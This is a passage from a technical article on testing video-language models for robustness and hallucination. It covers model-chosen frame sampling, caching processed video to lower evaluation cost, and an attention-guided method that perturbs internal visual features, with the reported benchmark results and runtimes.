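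A newer option is to let the model choose what to watch. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) reports that this cut token use in one long-video test from 397,600 to 47,700 per query, while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. In a perturbation test, however, the model may watch different parts of the original and altered clips, so a changed answer could come from that choice. The test also can't show how the model handles alterations in parts it skips.

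### Reusing the processed video

If just the question changes, the model needs to process the video only once, because the evaluator can place the video before the question and store the result in a cache. Gemini 3.8 Flash charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, so the visual tokens for 1,000 clips with 16 rewordings each cost about $9 instead of $57, plus about $2 for each hour of storage. Gemini 4 Argon charges a twentieth of the normal price, which reduces the cost from $305 to about $32 before any storage charge.

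Caching also reduces the compute needed to ask several different questions about one altered clip, but the model still has to generate its reasoning for each question.

A test that only rewords the question does not measure how the model responds to changes in the video, so a model that ignores the video can pass it easily. In *Uncertainty-o*, rewording alone raised the AUROC by 0.014 and altering the video alone raised it by 0.025. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if each reveals different errors. A compromise that takes little compute is to cache the original and two or three altered clips, then ask every rewording of the question about each clip.

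### Altering the model's internal features

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can skip the altered video and change the numbers that represent it. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, do this to improve answers, not to test robustness. Their method has four steps:

1. The model encodes the video as usual, which gives a list of numbers for each visual token.
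2. The program measures attention to the video, the share of weight that one layer of the language model gives to visual tokens when it is about to answer.
3. It changes the visual tokens in small steps that reduce this share, and limits the total change relative to the size of the original numbers.
4. At each word of the answer, it compares the scores from the original and weakened versions and favours words that depend on the video.

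If a word scores *z* with the original video and *z*⁻ with the weakened one, its new score is

(1 + *α*)*z* − *αz*⁻,

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "red" scores 5 with the video and 3 without much of it, while "blue" scores 5.2 and 5.1. With *α* = 1, "red" rises to 7 and "blue" only to 5.3, so the model switches to the answer that the video supports.

The method scored best in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On EventHallusion, which tests whether models invent events, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 40.2% to 51.5%. Replacing the chosen direction with random noise of the same size gave only 41.4%. The noise also hardly changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest competing answer on the benchmarks where Cai and colleagues measured it. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor measure of its effect, and a test that adds random noise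 could make a fragile model look robust.

In another control, closer to a robustness test, Cai and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer directly from the weakened tokens. On Video-MME, attention to the video fell to about a tenth of its original level for the typical question, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, from 51.9% to 51.2%. Information may still have reached the answer through other layers, or the model may have used the video little to begin with. Running the same questions without any video would help distinguish these explanations.

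The method saves less time than one might expect. It took 3.8 to 6.3 times as long as a normal answer because it has to calculate how each change affects attention. Another method, which repeatedly masks objects and frames, took 18 to 23 times as long, but one that gives the model fewer frames took only 2.0 to 2.3 times as long. The method mainly saves file handling, since it doesn't require making, storing or re-encoding an altered clip.

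There is also no altered clip to watch, only a changed list of numbers, so the evaluator can't check whether the bus is still red and the original answer should still hold. The test bypasses the image encoder too, where a shift of a few pixels or a compression fault first takes effect.
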